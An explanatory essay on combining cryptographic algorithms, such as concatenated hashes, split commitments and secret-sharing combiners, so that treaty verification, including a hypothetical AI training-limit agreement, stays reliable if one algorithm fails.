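# Combining Cryptographic Algorithms So That Treaty Verification Survives the Failure of One

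## What treaty verification asks of cryptography

Treaty verification means checking whether a state does what it has promised. Part of it relies on cryptography. When sensors or computers in one country report to another, codes and digital signatures let the recipient tell genuine reports from forged ones. Almost all of these techniques depend on algorithms that nobody has broken yet, but occasionally somebody breaks one, sometimes after decades of use. An agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) between rival states would need its evidence to remain reliable for a very long time. One safeguard is to combine two or more algorithms so that the evidence remains reliable even if one of them fails.

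### Seismic stations on the other side's soil

In the early 1970s Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on unmanned seismic stations for a proposed comprehensive ban on nuclear tests. The stations would stand on Soviet soil, record ground movements and send the data to the United States. Gustavus Simmons, in *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* (1987), describes two demands that at first seem incompatible. The United States, as the inspecting state, needed proof that nobody on the Soviet side had altered or invented the data. The Soviet Union, as the inspected state, needed to read everything that left its territory, because otherwise the station could also send other kinds of intelligence.

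Military practice at the time met the first demand but not the second. The sender added a secret code word to the message and encrypted the two together, so that nobody could remove the code word and attach it to a false message. But this made the whole transmission unreadable to outsiders, so the Soviets could not have read messages sent from their own country.

In 1972 Simmons and two colleagues, R. E. D. Stewart and P. A. Stokes, found a compromise. The station sent the seismic data in readable form. It also encrypted the data block by block, feeding each result into the encryption of the next block, to produce a short string that depended on every bit. It encrypted this string once more and attached it as an authenticator, now called a message authentication code. The Soviets could read the data at once. After the transmission, the Americans gave them the key they needed to compute the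 authenticator themselves and check that it matched.

Both sides relied on the same hard problem. To forge data, the Soviets would have had to work out the key from the data and authenticators they had seen. To hide a message in the authenticator, the Americans would have had to find a key that turned the genuine data into the string they wanted. The Soviets still had to take the last transmission on trust during the waiting time, but a fresh key for each short block of data could shrink that time to roughly the delay of a two-way satellite link. Sandia fielded an unattended station, the National Seismic Station, in the late 1970s. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989), the station authenticated its data in one-second blocks and destroyed its keys if anyone tried to raise the instruments from the borehole.

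Public-key cryptography, which reached the open literature in 1976, removed the wait. It uses a pair of keys. The holder of the secret key produces the protected message, and anyone with the other key can check it but cannot produce a new one. The station would hold the secret key in the borehole, and the Soviets would have the checking key from the start. They could hold each transmission in a buffer, confirm that it contained only seismic data and the agreed labels (station number, date, message number), and then release it.

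The United States still knew the secret key, so the Soviet Union could dismiss a damning seismogram as an American fabrication, and nobody could prove otherwise to a third party. This hardly matters if the only American response to a violation is to leave the treaty, but a great deal if the United States has to convince the United Nations. Sandia eventually solved this by chaining three or more independent authentication channels, one for each party and one for each arbiter. All participants share the checking keys, but each builds its own equipment and keeps its own secret key, so a forger needs every secret key. In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons writes that each participant has to trust only the part it contributed. Sandia chose this design because the parties distrusted each other's equipment, not because it feared a broken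 algorithm. But the participants could use different algorithms, in which case the chain also helps if one is broken.

Ross Anderson's chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) describes another safeguard, in which the seismic package generates its own key after both sides have sealed it, so that neither can later disown a signature by claiming that a defector took the key. One side builds several devices, and the other dismantles a sample of them to check for hidden functions in the hardware.

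Newer designs keep the host's right to look at the data first. The Red Box, a warhead-monitoring device described by Benz, Tolk and Tanner (2014), signs the data and sends them to the host, which reviews them and only then forwards them to the inspecting side.

### The test-ban network today

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. The CTBTO, the treaty's organisation in Vienna, now runs a worldwide monitoring network. *Disaster Recovery in the CTBTO* (Sudakov, 2025) counts 306 certified facilities, which record seismic waves, underwater sound, infrasound and airborne radioactivity.

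Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes how the network authenticates its data. A security token at the station generates a key pair. The public key goes to a certificate authority, which issues a certificate tying the key to the station. The station signs each frame of data with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature algorithm, and SHA-2, a family of hash functions. The data centre in Vienna and the national data centres fetch the certificates and check the signatures, and the Vienna centre excludes data that fails the check from event detection. Commands to the stations carry signatures too. The CTBTO still trains station staff to generate keys and install certificates, as in its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*, a course scheduled for April 2026.

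Sandia's slides list only one signature algorithm, ECDSA, so there is no second one to fall back on if it fails. The system would then rely on switches that report any intrusion into the equipment vault, and on analysts who compare each station's signals with those of the rest of the network.

In *Experiences of establishing trust in a distributed system*, Crawford and Chadwick describe a very similar project, begun in 1999 for an international monitoring organisation that they do not name (the description fits the CTBTO). Its designers briefly considered a mix of algorithms but dropped the idea, partly because they foresaw problems with mixed systems. Politics narrowed the choice further, as a number of governments did not want to help spread RSA, which can encrypt as well as sign, and preferred a signature-only algorithm.

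Treaty equipment also stays in use for a long time. Many of the network's stations are only now nearing the end of their working lives, after 25 years (CTBTO, 2025). An algorithm installed in such a station must either stay secure for that long or be replaceable.

### State A and State B

Suppose that State A and State B agree in 2027 to limit the training of large AI models. State A keeps detailed records of every training run but regards them as commercial and military secrets, so at first it gives State B only a short hash of each record. Devices in State A's data centres measure power draw and chip activity and sign the measurements. A signed statement by a device about itself or its measurements is called an attestation. In 2042, State B's inspectors may pick a sample of the old records, which State A must then disclose. The arrangement depends on a few basic cryptographic building blocks,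 called primitives, and which state is harmed depends on which primitive fails.

A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for SHA-256. Anyone can compute the hash of a file. With a good hash function, nobody can find two different inputs with the same hash (collision resistance) or a different input with the same hash as a given one (second-preimage resistance).

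A commitment is a short value that State A publishes now to fix a record it may open later. To commit to a record m, State A picks a long random string r and publishes c = H(r ‖ m), the hash of the two joined. In 2042 it reveals r and m, and the inspectors recompute the hash. The commitment should be binding, so that State A cannot open it to a different record, and hiding, so that State B learns nothing about the record before State A opens it. Without the random string, State B could hash every plausible version of a short record and see which one matches.

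Binding protects State B, so State A gains when it fails. State A can cheat most easily with a collision. In 2027 it prepares a truthful record and a harmless one with the same hash, publishes the hash, and in 2042 opens the harmless one. It must find the collision before it publishes, so a collision attack found in 2035 comes too late to change the records of 2027, although State B may well wonder whether State A knew of the attack earlier. Replacing the record behind an existing commitment takes a second-preimage attack, which is far harder to find but would also work on old records. If hiding fails, State B gains, and it already holds all the old commitments. A 256-bit hash cannot contain a whole training log, which limits the damage, but State B could use the hash to confirm a good guess.

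A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message and that anyone can check with the matching public key. As Omura explains in *Novel Applications of Cryptography in Digital Communications* (1990), the signer normally signs the hash of the message, so a broken hash function can make signatures forgeable even if the signature scheme is sound. If the devices' signature algorithm fails, State A could invent readings that show idle chips, and State B could invent readings that show a forbidden training run. State A could also disown genuine readings as forgeries. A later break mostly harms new signatures, because nobody can alter the readings that State B checked and stored in 2027. The exception is an old signature that an inspector first sees after the break, say in 2042. The inspector can't tell whether it is fifteen years old or a week old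 without a dated record from before the break, such as a commitment to the signed reading.

Key exchange lets two parties who share no secret obtain one by sending each other public messages, which they then use to encrypt their traffic. In the Diffie-Hellman method, both sides know a large prime p and a number a. One side picks a secret x and sends aˣ mod p, the other picks a secret y and sends aʸ mod p, and both can then compute the shared secret, aˣʸ mod p. As far as anyone knows, an eavesdropper who sees only the two messages would have to recover x or y to compute that secret.

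In the example, key exchange protects reports on their way to State B, after State A has read them. State B receives the reports anyway, so a failure would benefit a third state that wants State A's secrets. With key exchange, even a later break fully exposes past reports, because an eavesdropper can store the traffic in 2027 and decrypt it whenever the break comes. In 1990, Omura recommended 512-bit primes. In 2015, researchers showed that after a week of preparatory computation on one such prime, they could recover an individual key in about a minute.

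A random number generator supplies the unpredictable bits behind all of this: the signing keys, the secrets x and y, the string r in each commitment. It usually gathers some physical noise and stretches it with an algorithm. Whoever can predict its output gains, and the likeliest candidate is the state that designed or supplied it. The harm extends to old encrypted traffic and unopened records as well as to new signatures. (Random numbers inside a signature can also carry a hidden message, as Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, showed.)

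Most of these primitives rest on a hardness assumption, the belief that nobody can solve a certain mathematical problem, such as factoring a very large number, in a feasible amount of time. The belief is based on many failed attempts, not on a proof. Authentication codes with provable security do exist, but they use up so much secret key that they suit few practical systems. These assumptions can fail quickly. At a conference in 1984, Simmons based his most practical construction on a new signature scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir, whose security was supposed to depend on factoring. Within a week, J. M. Pollard had broken the scheme without factoring. When an assumption fails, every primitive that rests on it is at risk at once, and whoever discovers the failure first and keeps it secret has the advantage.

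### Different designs, different failures

It therefore seems sensible not to depend on one algorithm. Engineers call this general idea design diversity. In N-version programming, which Algirdas Avižienis and Liming Chen proposed in the 1970s, separate teams independently write a program from the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and takes the majority result. The versions are meant not to fail together, because different teams should make different mistakes. Five checks that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only one time in 100,000, provided their failures are independent. Anderson describes a case in which they were not. In 2007, all five of the US Air Force's checks missed six live nuclear warheads that went onto a plane by mistake, because people skipped steps and relied on one another. The cryptographic version would be to put two signatures of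 different design on every reading, so that State A has to break both. Its value depends on how likely a single discovery is to break the two together.

### A sound signature on a false record

Cryptography protects the link between a record and its commitment, but it does not make the record true. If State A writes a false log in 2027 and commits to it, the hash will still match in 2042. A valid signature on a power reading proves that a particular key signed it, but does not rule out that somebody had moved the sensor to a different cable. Simmons's 1988 paper explicitly assumes a working data acquisition system and deals only with manipulation of the data.

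Assurance about the measurements has to come from elsewhere. In the design Anderson describes, the seismometers sit in a steel tube in a hole backfilled with concrete. The assembly is so solid that the seismometers register most attempts to tamper with it. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper by Li, Vavrek and Peisert on detecting tampered gamma spectrometers by testing detectors against each other. An AI agreement would need something comparable, such as independent power readings that a false training log would have to match. To cheat, State A would then have to invent a whole consistent history in 2027, before it knew which records the inspectors would pick, and the commitments would keep it from revising that history afterwards.

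## Robust combiners: what can be combined, and whom the result protects

A robust combiner joins several schemes for the same task into one that stays secure even if some of them fail. Signing every reading with two signature schemes of different design is a simple example. In 1981 C. A. Asmuth and G. R. Blakley published a way to join two encryption schemes when only one of them can be trusted. Herzberg (2005) studied such constructions more systematically in *On tolerant cryptographic constructions*. *On Robust Combiners for Oblivious Transfer and Other Primitives* (Harnik, Kilian and colleagues, 2005) gave the definition that later authors adopted.

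A (k,n)-robust combiner for a primitive builds one scheme for that primitive from n components. The combined scheme must be secure if at least k of the components are, and nobody has to know which ones. It must also run in polynomial time, which roughly means that its running time stays manageable as the keys get longer and the number of components grows. Signing a reading with two signature schemes gives a (1,2)-robust combiner if inspectors accept the reading only when both signatures are valid.

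Taken literally, this definition would let a combiner ignore its components and run a secure scheme of its own. Harnik and colleagues therefore define a stricter kind, the black-box combiner. It may use the components only through their inputs and outputs, and its security proof must turn any successful attack on the combination into attacks on at least n − k + 1 components. If at least k components are secure, at most n − k can be broken, so no attack on the combination can succeed.

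One-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, show how such a proof works. Given two candidates f₁ and f₂, define F(x, y) = f₁(x) ‖ f₂(y). Suppose someone has a method for reversing F. To reverse f₁ on a value v, they pick a random y, compute f₂(y), apply the method to v ‖ f₂(y), and keep the first half of the answer. The same trick works for f₂. Anyone who can reverse F can therefore reverse both functions, so F is one-way if either of them is.

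The choice of k affects reliability. If each component has a 10% chance of failing during the life of a treaty, and the failures are independent, a (1,2) combiner has a 1% chance of failing. A (2,3) combiner fails if at least two of its three components do, which has a 2.8% chance of happening. It needs an extra component and is less reliable, so it only makes sense where no practical (1,2) combiner exists. That can be the case for primitives that protect two parties against each other, because a component may fail to protect one party but still protect the other.

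### Encrypting twice

A stream cipher stretches a key into a long, random-looking string, the keystream. It combines this with the message bit by bit using XOR, which gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. A sender can XOR the keystreams of two ciphers onto the same message. Maurer and Massey (1993) prove in *Cascade Ciphers* that the combined keystream is at least as hard to predict as the harder of the two, provided that the keys are independent. Anyone who could predict the combined keystream could also predict either cipher's keystream, by generating the other under a key of their own choosing. If the keys are not independent, this guarantee can fail. For example, if both layers use the same cipher and key, the keystreams cancel and the message is sent unencrypted.

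Other ciphers transform the message block by block. Two of them can form a cascade, in which the second cipher encrypts the output of the first. It seems obvious that a cascade is at least as strong as its strongest cipher, and Shimon Even and Oded Goldreich published a proof of this in 1985. Maurer and Massey point out that the proof only covers attackers who cannot exploit any knowledge of which messages are likely. Real attackers usually can. Their counterexample uses an alphabet of four letters and two ciphers, each with two equally likely keys:

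| | A becomes | B becomes | C becomes | D becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cipher, key 0 | C | D | A | B |
| First cipher, key 1 | C | D | B | A |
| Second cipher, key 0 | C | D | A | B |
| Second cipher, key 1 | D | C | A | B |

Suppose the sender only ever writes A or B. The first cipher is then worthless, because it turns A into C and B into D under both keys, while the second is perfect, because it turns A and B each into C or D with equal probability. But in the cascade, the first cipher turns A into C and B into D, and the second turns them back into A and B, whatever the keys. The cascade therefore reveals every message, even though the second cipher alone would have hidden it.

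In general, a cascade is only guaranteed to be as hard to break as its first cipher. An attacker who is given all the later keys can remove the later layers, but must still break the first cipher. The later keys do not help with this, because they are independent of the first key and the attacker could have generated such keys without help. If the order of the ciphers makes no difference, as with keystreams, any of them can be treated as the first, so the cascade is as strong as the strongest. State A, whose secrets the encryption protects, should therefore apply first the cipher it trusts most.

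Modern definitions of security mostly remove this problem. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker picks any two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one, and must tell which was encrypted. Herzberg (2009) proves in *Folklore, practice and theory of robust combiners* that a cascade withstands this attack if either component does. The four-letter example is consistent with this result because its second cipher always turns C into A and D into B, so an attacker who picks C and D can tell which was encrypted.

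Some attackers can do more, for instance send altered ciphertexts to the recipient and learn how they decrypt. Herzberg finds that a cascade is still robust if the attacker has to do this before seeing the target ciphertext, but not if the attacker can continue afterwards with anything except the target itself. Suppose that the outer layer has failed. The attacker removes it, encrypts the inner ciphertext again with fresh randomness, and obtains a different ciphertext with the same message inside. The rules allow the attacker to ask for its decryption, so the strength of the inner layer is irrelevant. (A cascade does survive a milder version, in which the recipient refuses to reveal either of the attacker's two chosen messages.)

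This weakness went unnoticed for some time. In February 2003 the European project NESSIE, which evaluated cryptographic algorithms, suggested multiple encryption under different assumptions for long-term security. Zhang, Hanaoka and colleagues (2003) warned that multiple encryption may not provide that security against such adaptive attacks. Dodis and Katz, in *Chosen-Ciphertext Security of Multiple Encryption*, found the flaw in all then existing schemes, even when each component resists the attack on its own, and gave general constructions that avoid it. The flaw matters for State A's reports if a third state can send altered ciphertexts to State B's receiving system and observe how it reacts.

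Asmuth and Blakley's method splits the message between two encryption schemes instead of layering them. The sender picks a random string r, encrypts r with one scheme, and encrypts the XOR of the message and r with the other. Someone who breaks only one scheme sees a random string. Harnik and colleagues combine two key exchanges in a similar way, by XORing the resulting keys. For integrity, it is enough to apply both algorithms to the message and keep both outputs. Herzberg shows that two authentication codes or two signatures are secure together if either is, and two hashes side by side likewise resist collisions if either hash function does.

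### Two commitments to one record

A commitment must be hiding, to protect State A, and binding, to protect State B. Suppose the two states agree to use two commitment schemes, Com₁ and Com₂, because they do not want to rely on either alone.

State A could commit to the same record m twice, with independent random strings r₁ and r₂, and publish

Com₁(m, r₁) ‖ Com₂(m, r₂).

To pass off a different record in 2042, the committing state would have to open both commitments in the pair to that record, which requires breaking the binding of both schemes. State B can learn the record by breaking the hiding of only one scheme, so it can attack the weaker one. The pair is therefore binding if either scheme is binding, but hiding only if both are hiding.

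Splitting the record has the opposite effect. State A picks a random string s as long as the record and publishes

Com₁(s, r₁) ‖ Com₂(m ⊕ s, r₂),

where ⊕ stands for XOR. When State A opens both halves, the inspectors XOR them and recover m. If the record is 1011 and s is 0110, the second half contains 1101. Should one scheme fail to hide its contents, State B sees either 0110 or 1101, and each of these on its own is a random string. But now State A only has to break the binding of one scheme. If it can reopen the first half as 0010, the inspectors compute 0010 ⊕ 1101 = 1111, which is a different record.

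*Robust Combiners* (Pietrzak, 2007) gives a short proof that the split pair hides a one-bit record if either scheme hides. Suppose State B has a method for guessing the bit in a split pair somewhat better than chance. To attack Com₁ alone, State B takes a Com₁ commitment to an unknown bit b, commits to a random bit s with Com₂, and applies its method to the pair. The method returns a guess at b ⊕ s, and because State B knows s, this gives it an equally good guess at b. The same attack works on Com₂, so the method would break both schemes.

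In negotiations, State B would presumably ask for copying and State A for splitting. Herzberg considers a third option, a commitment to a commitment, but it also preserves only hiding. Harnik and colleagues report that no (1,2) combiner can preserve both hiding and binding if it uses the schemes only through their inputs and outputs. For some types of commitment, they describe a workaround that turns each scheme into a one-way function, joins the functions as above, and builds a new commitment from the result. Pietrzak calls such workarounds extremely inefficient and of theoretical interest only.

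### A third scheme

With three schemes, State A can preserve both properties using secret sharing, which Adi Shamir introduced in 1979. State A treats the record as a number m, picks a random number a, and uses the line f(x) = m + ax to compute three shares, f(1), f(2) and f(3). Any two shares determine the line, and therefore the record m = f(0), while a single share is compatible with every possible record. This is exactly true only if the arithmetic is done in a finite field, such as the integers modulo a prime. State A commits to each share with a different scheme. At the inspection it opens all three commitments, and the inspectors check that the points lie on one line before reading the record.

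In arithmetic modulo 11, a record of 4 and a slope of 2 give the shares 6, 8 and 10. If the first scheme fails completely, State B learns the 6, but every record from 0 to 10 is consistent with that share for exactly one slope, so State B knows no more about the record than before. The failure also lets State A open the first commitment to any number, but the other two commitments still bind it to 8 and 10. The line through these two points gives a first share of 6 and a record of 4. If State A opened the first commitment to any other number, the three points would not lie on a line, and the inspectors would reject them.

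A scheme may also fail to protect one party while still protecting the other. In *Robuster Combiners for Oblivious Transfer*, Meier, Przydatek and Wullschleger therefore define an (α, β; n)-robust combiner, which is secure if at least α of its n components protect one party and at least β protect the other. They adapt a construction of Herzberg's and prove that secret sharing gives such a combiner for commitments whenever α + β > n, where α is the number of schemes that hide and β the number that bind. State A splits the record into shares so that recovering it requires n − α + 1 of them.

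With three schemes, at least two must hide and at least two must bind, but not necessarily the same two. One scheme might only hide, another only bind, and the third do both. Harnik's original definition guarantees nothing in that case, because only one of the three is fully secure. Copying and splitting are the two extremes of the same construction. If one share is enough to recover the record, every commitment contains the whole record, and if all shares are needed, the sharing does the same job as the XOR split.

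The main difficulty is finding a third scheme worth trusting. Each share is as long as the record, so State A has to disclose three times as much data at an inspection, although the published commitments can stay short.

### Hiding without an assumption

Two schemes are enough if one of the properties cannot fail. A commitment can be either hiding or binding against opponents with unlimited computing power, but not both. Halevi and Micali's *Practical and Provably-Secure Commitment Schemes from Collision-Free Hashing* constructs a commitment that hides the record even from a recipient with unlimited computing power, using only a hash function and some simple algebra. The plain commitment H(r ‖ m) does not provably achieve this, because a collision-resistant hash function can still leak some bits of its input.

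In their scheme, State A first computes the hash H(m) of the record. It picks a random string x, about six times as long as the hash, and a random function h from a certain simple family (multiplication by a random matrix, for instance) such that h(x) = H(m). It publishes H(x) and a description of h. To open the commitment, it reveals m and x, and the inspectors check that x hashes to the published value and that h(x) = H(m).

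H(x) is much shorter than x, so a huge number of strings x could have produced it. A random h spreads these strings almost evenly over all possible values of H(m), so the published data look practically the same for every record. State B's small remaining advantage shrinks exponentially with the length of the hash. This argument relies only on H's short output, so it holds even if H is a very bad hash function. Binding does depend on H, because to open the commitment to two different records, State A would need a collision, either between two records or between two strings x.

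State A can now commit to the same record twice with this scheme, using a different hash function each time. The combined commitment is binding if either hash function is collision resistant, and its hiding does not depend on either.

| Arrangement | Binding, which protects State B, needs | Hiding, which protects State A, needs |
|---|---|---|
| Same record in two schemes | either scheme | both schemes |
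| Record split by XOR over two schemes | both schemes | either scheme |
| 2-of-3 sharing over three schemes | any two schemes | any two schemes |
| Same record in two Halevi–Micali schemes | either hash function | good random numbers only |

The last arrangement seems to fit the agreement between State A and State B best. Hiding most needs unconditional protection, because a later discovery can reveal what old commitments hide, while a collision found later comes too late to help State A. If State B is still worried, it can ask for a third hash function without weakening State A's secrecy. State A must generate its own random numbers, because anyone who could predict x could test guesses at the record.

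Conversely, if both schemes bind unconditionally, an XOR split hides the record if either scheme hides it. State A bears the remaining risk that both schemes fail to hide it.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

State A may prefer never to open a record. It could instead use a zero-knowledge proof to convince State B that a committed training log stays below the agreed limit. The proof should protect State B by being sound, meaning that State A cannot prove a false statement, and protect State A by being zero-knowledge, meaning that State B learns nothing except that the statement is true.

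If the states require proofs of the same statement in two different proof systems, a false statement can be accepted only if both systems are unsound. But State A has to use the secret log in both proofs, and either one may leak it. The copied commitment has the same tradeoff, with binding in place of soundness.

Secret sharing is harder to apply here. If State A divided the log into shares and used each proof system to prove something about one share, no single proof could establish that the log stays below the limit, because one share carries no information about the log. *How to Share an NP Statement or Combiners for Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Applebaum and Kachlon, 2025) replaces the original statement with n linked statements that have some of their secret data in common. The data behind any t of these statements are enough to reconstruct a valid solution to the original one, but the data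 behind any t − 1 reveal nothing. State A commits to all the data bit by bit, then proves each statement about the committed data in a different proof system.

The combined proof is sound and zero-knowledge if t_s of the systems are sound, t_z are zero-knowledge, and t_s + t_z > n. Meier and colleagues have the same condition for commitments, and again three systems can tolerate the complete failure of one. But the commitment scheme that links the statements is a new point of failure. It is unconditionally binding in Applebaum and Kachlon's construction, so State A could use an XOR split over two such schemes to protect the commitment's hiding.

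The same construction also helps with non-interactive proof systems, many of which need a public string from a trusted source. Whoever generates this string dishonestly may be able to prove false statements. Applebaum and Kachlon let several authorities each publish a string without contacting one another. If only State A and State B publish strings, State B can rely only on its own for soundness, and State A only on its own for secrecy. The condition fails because the sum of these counts, two, does not exceed the number of strings. A third string from a source both states trust would give each state two strings to rely on, and the sum of four would exceed three.

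### Oblivious transfer

Even the theory is unfavourable for some primitives, such as oblivious transfer. In oblivious transfer, a sender holds two bits and a receiver chooses one. The receiver learns only the chosen bit, and the sender does not learn which one that was. This primitive is an important building block for secure computation, in which several parties compute a joint result from data they keep secret from each other. Two states could use secure computation to compare confidential figures, for instance.

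Harnik and colleagues prove that oblivious transfer has no transparent black-box (1,2)-robust combiner. They consider two candidate protocols, P and Q, in two imaginary worlds, one where only Q is secure and one where only P is. The combiner cannot distinguish these worlds, so it would have to be secure in both.

Now suppose the two parties run the combiner without P and Q. The sender plays the part of P, the receiver plays the part of Q, and each answers the other's requests openly. The sender then sees everything that goes into P, just like a cheating sender in the first world, and the receiver sees everything that goes into Q, just like a cheating receiver in the second. But the parties now rely on no hardness assumption, and oblivious transfer is impossible without one, so one of them can cheat. If the sender can cheat, the same method works in the first world, and if the receiver can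 cheat, the same method works in the second. Either way, the combiner fails in a world where it should have been secure.

This argument requires the sender in the first world to notice every use of P, including the receiver's, so the result is limited to transparent combiners. In a transparent combiner, a party that computes a message with one of the components must always send that message to the other party. The result therefore doesn't cover combiners that run a component in private and use its output in some other way.

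Meier and Przydatek's *On Robust Combiners for Private Information Retrieval and Other Primitives* shows that such private use can be powerful. It studies a closely related primitive, private information retrieval, in which a user fetches entry i from a database of n entries without revealing i to the server. In its (1,2) combiner, the user picks a random position t and requests it with the first scheme. The server makes n copies of the database, each rotated by one more place, and computes the answer to this request for every copy. It stores the answers as a new database instead of sending them. Exactly one of them contains entry i, and the user fetches that one with the second scheme. If the first scheme fails, the server learns t, and if the second fails, it learns which answer the user fetched. It needs both to work out i. The combiner is black-box but not transparent, because most of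 the answers never leave the server.

Harnik and colleagues leave open whether such a trick could work for oblivious transfer. Meier, Przydatek and Wullschleger answer the per-party version of the question using two trivial protocols. In one, the sender sends both bits, which keeps the receiver's choice perfectly secret. In the other, the receiver announces the choice and the sender sends only that bit, which perfectly protects the sender. If a combiner worked with α + β ≤ n, the parties could give it a mixture of these two protocols and obtain secure oblivious transfer without any assumption. No black-box combiner can do this, and any other kind of combiner that did would amount to constructing oblivious transfer from scratch. For α + β > n, Meier and colleagues construct an efficient combiner. Their impossibility result covers more kinds of construction than Harnik's, but the combiner it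 rules out is more demanding because it must work even if no single component is fully secure.

A (2,3) combiner does exist, and Harnik and colleagues build it in two stages. They first combine the three protocols in pairs, making three pairs. Within each pair, the receiver splits its choice by XOR between the two protocols, so the choice stays secret if either protocol protects the receiver. If two of the three protocols are secure, every pair protects the receiver and at least one pair also protects the sender. The sender then splits both of its bits by XOR across the three pairs, so one pair that protects the sender is enough. The construction takes only six calls to the underlying protocols.

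Two protocols can suffice if one party's protection needs no assumption, as with commitments. Harnik and colleagues note that some known protocols for oblivious transfer, based on factoring or on discrete logarithms (the problem behind Diffie-Hellman), protect the receiver unconditionally. A combiner for two of these only has to protect the sender, which it can do by splitting the sender's bits with XOR. Meier and colleagues give a combiner that works if at most one of the four protections (one for each party in each protocol) is missing, even if the parties do not know which. The parties run both protocols a second time with the roles of sender and receiver exchanged, convert the results back to the original direction, and combine the results of all four runs.

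## Combining hash functions

State A publishes a hash of every record, and its devices hash each reading before they sign it, so a broken hash function would damage most of the evidence at once. The simplest protection is to hash each record m with two functions and publish both results, H₁(m) ‖ H₂(m).

This works because if two different records m and m′ have the same combined hash, both halves of their hashes match. So H₁(m) = H₁(m′) and H₂(m) = H₂(m′), which means m and m′ collide under both functions.

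When a hash is formed by concatenating the outputs of two hash functions, any collision for the combined hash is also a collision for each function, so the combination resists collisions as long as either function does. With two 256-bit functions, the published value grows from 32 to 64 bytes.

The obvious way to find a collision is to hash many inputs until two results match. Among k inputs there are about k²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−n if the hash has n bits. About 2^(n/2) inputs are therefore enough, which is 2^128 for a 256-bit hash and 2^256 for a 512-bit one. Cryptographers long assumed that concatenating the outputs of two unrelated 256-bit functions would make collisions nearly as hard to find as in a 512-bit hash.

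### Many collisions for the price of a few

In 2004, Joux's *Multicollisions in Iterated Hash Functions* showed that this assumption was wrong for the most common type of hash function. An iterated hash function such as SHA-256 cuts the message into blocks and keeps an internal state, which for SHA-256 is as long as the final hash. A compression function f takes the current state and the next block and returns a new state. If two messages of equal length reach the same state at some point and continue identically, they have the same hash.

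Joux's attack exploits this by starting from the fixed initial state h₀ and searching for two different blocks, B₁ and B₁′, that lead to the same next state h₁. This takes about 2^(n/2) work. The attacker then finds two different blocks, B₂ and B₂′, that lead from h₁ to the same state h₂, and so on for t rounds. Either block can be used in each round, so the attacker has 2^t different messages with the same hash after only about t·2^(n/2) work. For a 256-bit function, three rounds give eight colliding messages with less than 2^130 work, compared with about 2^224 if the function had no internal structure to exploit.

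To find a collision in H₁(m) ‖ H₂(m) when both functions are 256-bit, the attacker runs 128 rounds on H₁. This takes 128 · 2^128 = 2^135 steps and yields 2^128 messages with the same H₁ hash. The attacker then applies H₂ to all of them. Since 2^128 inputs are enough to expect a collision in any 256-bit function, two of the messages probably have the same H₂ hash as well, and so collide under the pair. The whole attack takes about 2^135 steps, not the 2^256 expected for a 512-bit output. SHA-256 uses 64-byte blocks, so a colliding message of 128 blocks takes up only 8 kilobytes, which would be easy to hide in a training log.

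The attack works even if H₂ is a perfectly random function, so pairing SHA-256 with a function of a very different design, such as SHA3-256, doesn't prevent it. Leurent and Wang note in *The Sum Can Be Weaker Than Each Part* that the attack requires only one of the two functions to have an internal state as short as its output. The attack loses its advantage if each function's state is much longer than its output, as with SHA3-256 and SHA-512 truncated to 256 bits, because it needs collisions in the full state. But cryptographers have done little analysis of pairs of SHA-3-type functions, according to Leurent's slides *Generic Attacks on Double Block Length Hashing*.

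A third iterated function adds little collision resistance. Joux estimates that finding a collision in all three takes on the order of n²·2^(n/2) operations, or about 2^144 for 256-bit functions. To replace the record behind an old commitment, State A would need a second preimage, which takes about 2^257 operations to find for a pair of functions, compared with 2^256 for one.

None of this threatens SHA-256 in practice. When Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *Transcript Collision Attacks*, discussed the cost of such searches, the whole Bitcoin network could compute up to 2^59 SHA-256 hashes per second. At a million times that speed, 2^135 hashes would still take more than two billion years. The attack matters because it shows what a second function is good for. If one function fails, the other still demands 2^128 work, but if neither fails, the pair is only about 128 times as hard to break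 as one function. Concatenation is good insurance, but it adds little strength. (It is possible to do better in theory. Fischlin and Lehmann, in *Security-Amplifying Combiners for Collision-Resistant Hash Functions*, construct a combiner that is stronger than its components, though only in an idealised model.)

### MD5 and SHA-1 in early TLS

The designers of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, and of its predecessor SSL did not want to depend on one hash function, so they paired MD5 (128-bit output) with SHA-1 (160-bit output). Up to TLS 1.1, the two sides signed the concatenation of both hashes when they set up a connection.

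Bhargavan and Leurent estimate that finding a collision in the concatenation of MD5 and SHA-1 takes 2^67 operations, far fewer than the 2^144 its 288-bit output suggests. At the time, a collision took an estimated 2^61 operations for SHA-1 and only 2^16 for MD5, a matter of seconds on a desktop computer. The combined estimate follows from Joux's method, in which an attacker finds 64 successive SHA-1 collisions, taking 64 · 2^61 = 2^67 operations, and then searches the resulting 2^64 messages for an MD5 collision by brute force. MD5 therefore still multiplied the attacker's work by 64, even though it offered almost no collision resistance on its own.

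In *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, Leurent and Peyrin (2020) later cut the cost of a SHA-1 collision to about $11,000 in rented computing time. Sixty-four such collisions would cost about $700,000. Bhargavan and Leurent priced the remaining 2^64 MD5 computations at about $165,000, so a collision in both functions at once would cost less than a million dollars. A combiner can only be as good as its best component, and both SHA-1 and MD5 were weak by 2020.

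Version 1.2 of TLS dropped the pair and let the two sides agree on a single hash function. This was an improvement if they chose SHA-256, but many implementations also accepted MD5. Bhargavan and Leurent exploited this to impersonate a client. Their attacker sits between the client and the server and alters the messages in both directions, so that the two see different conversations with the same hash. The client's signature on one conversation is therefore valid for the other, and the attacker forwards it to the server.

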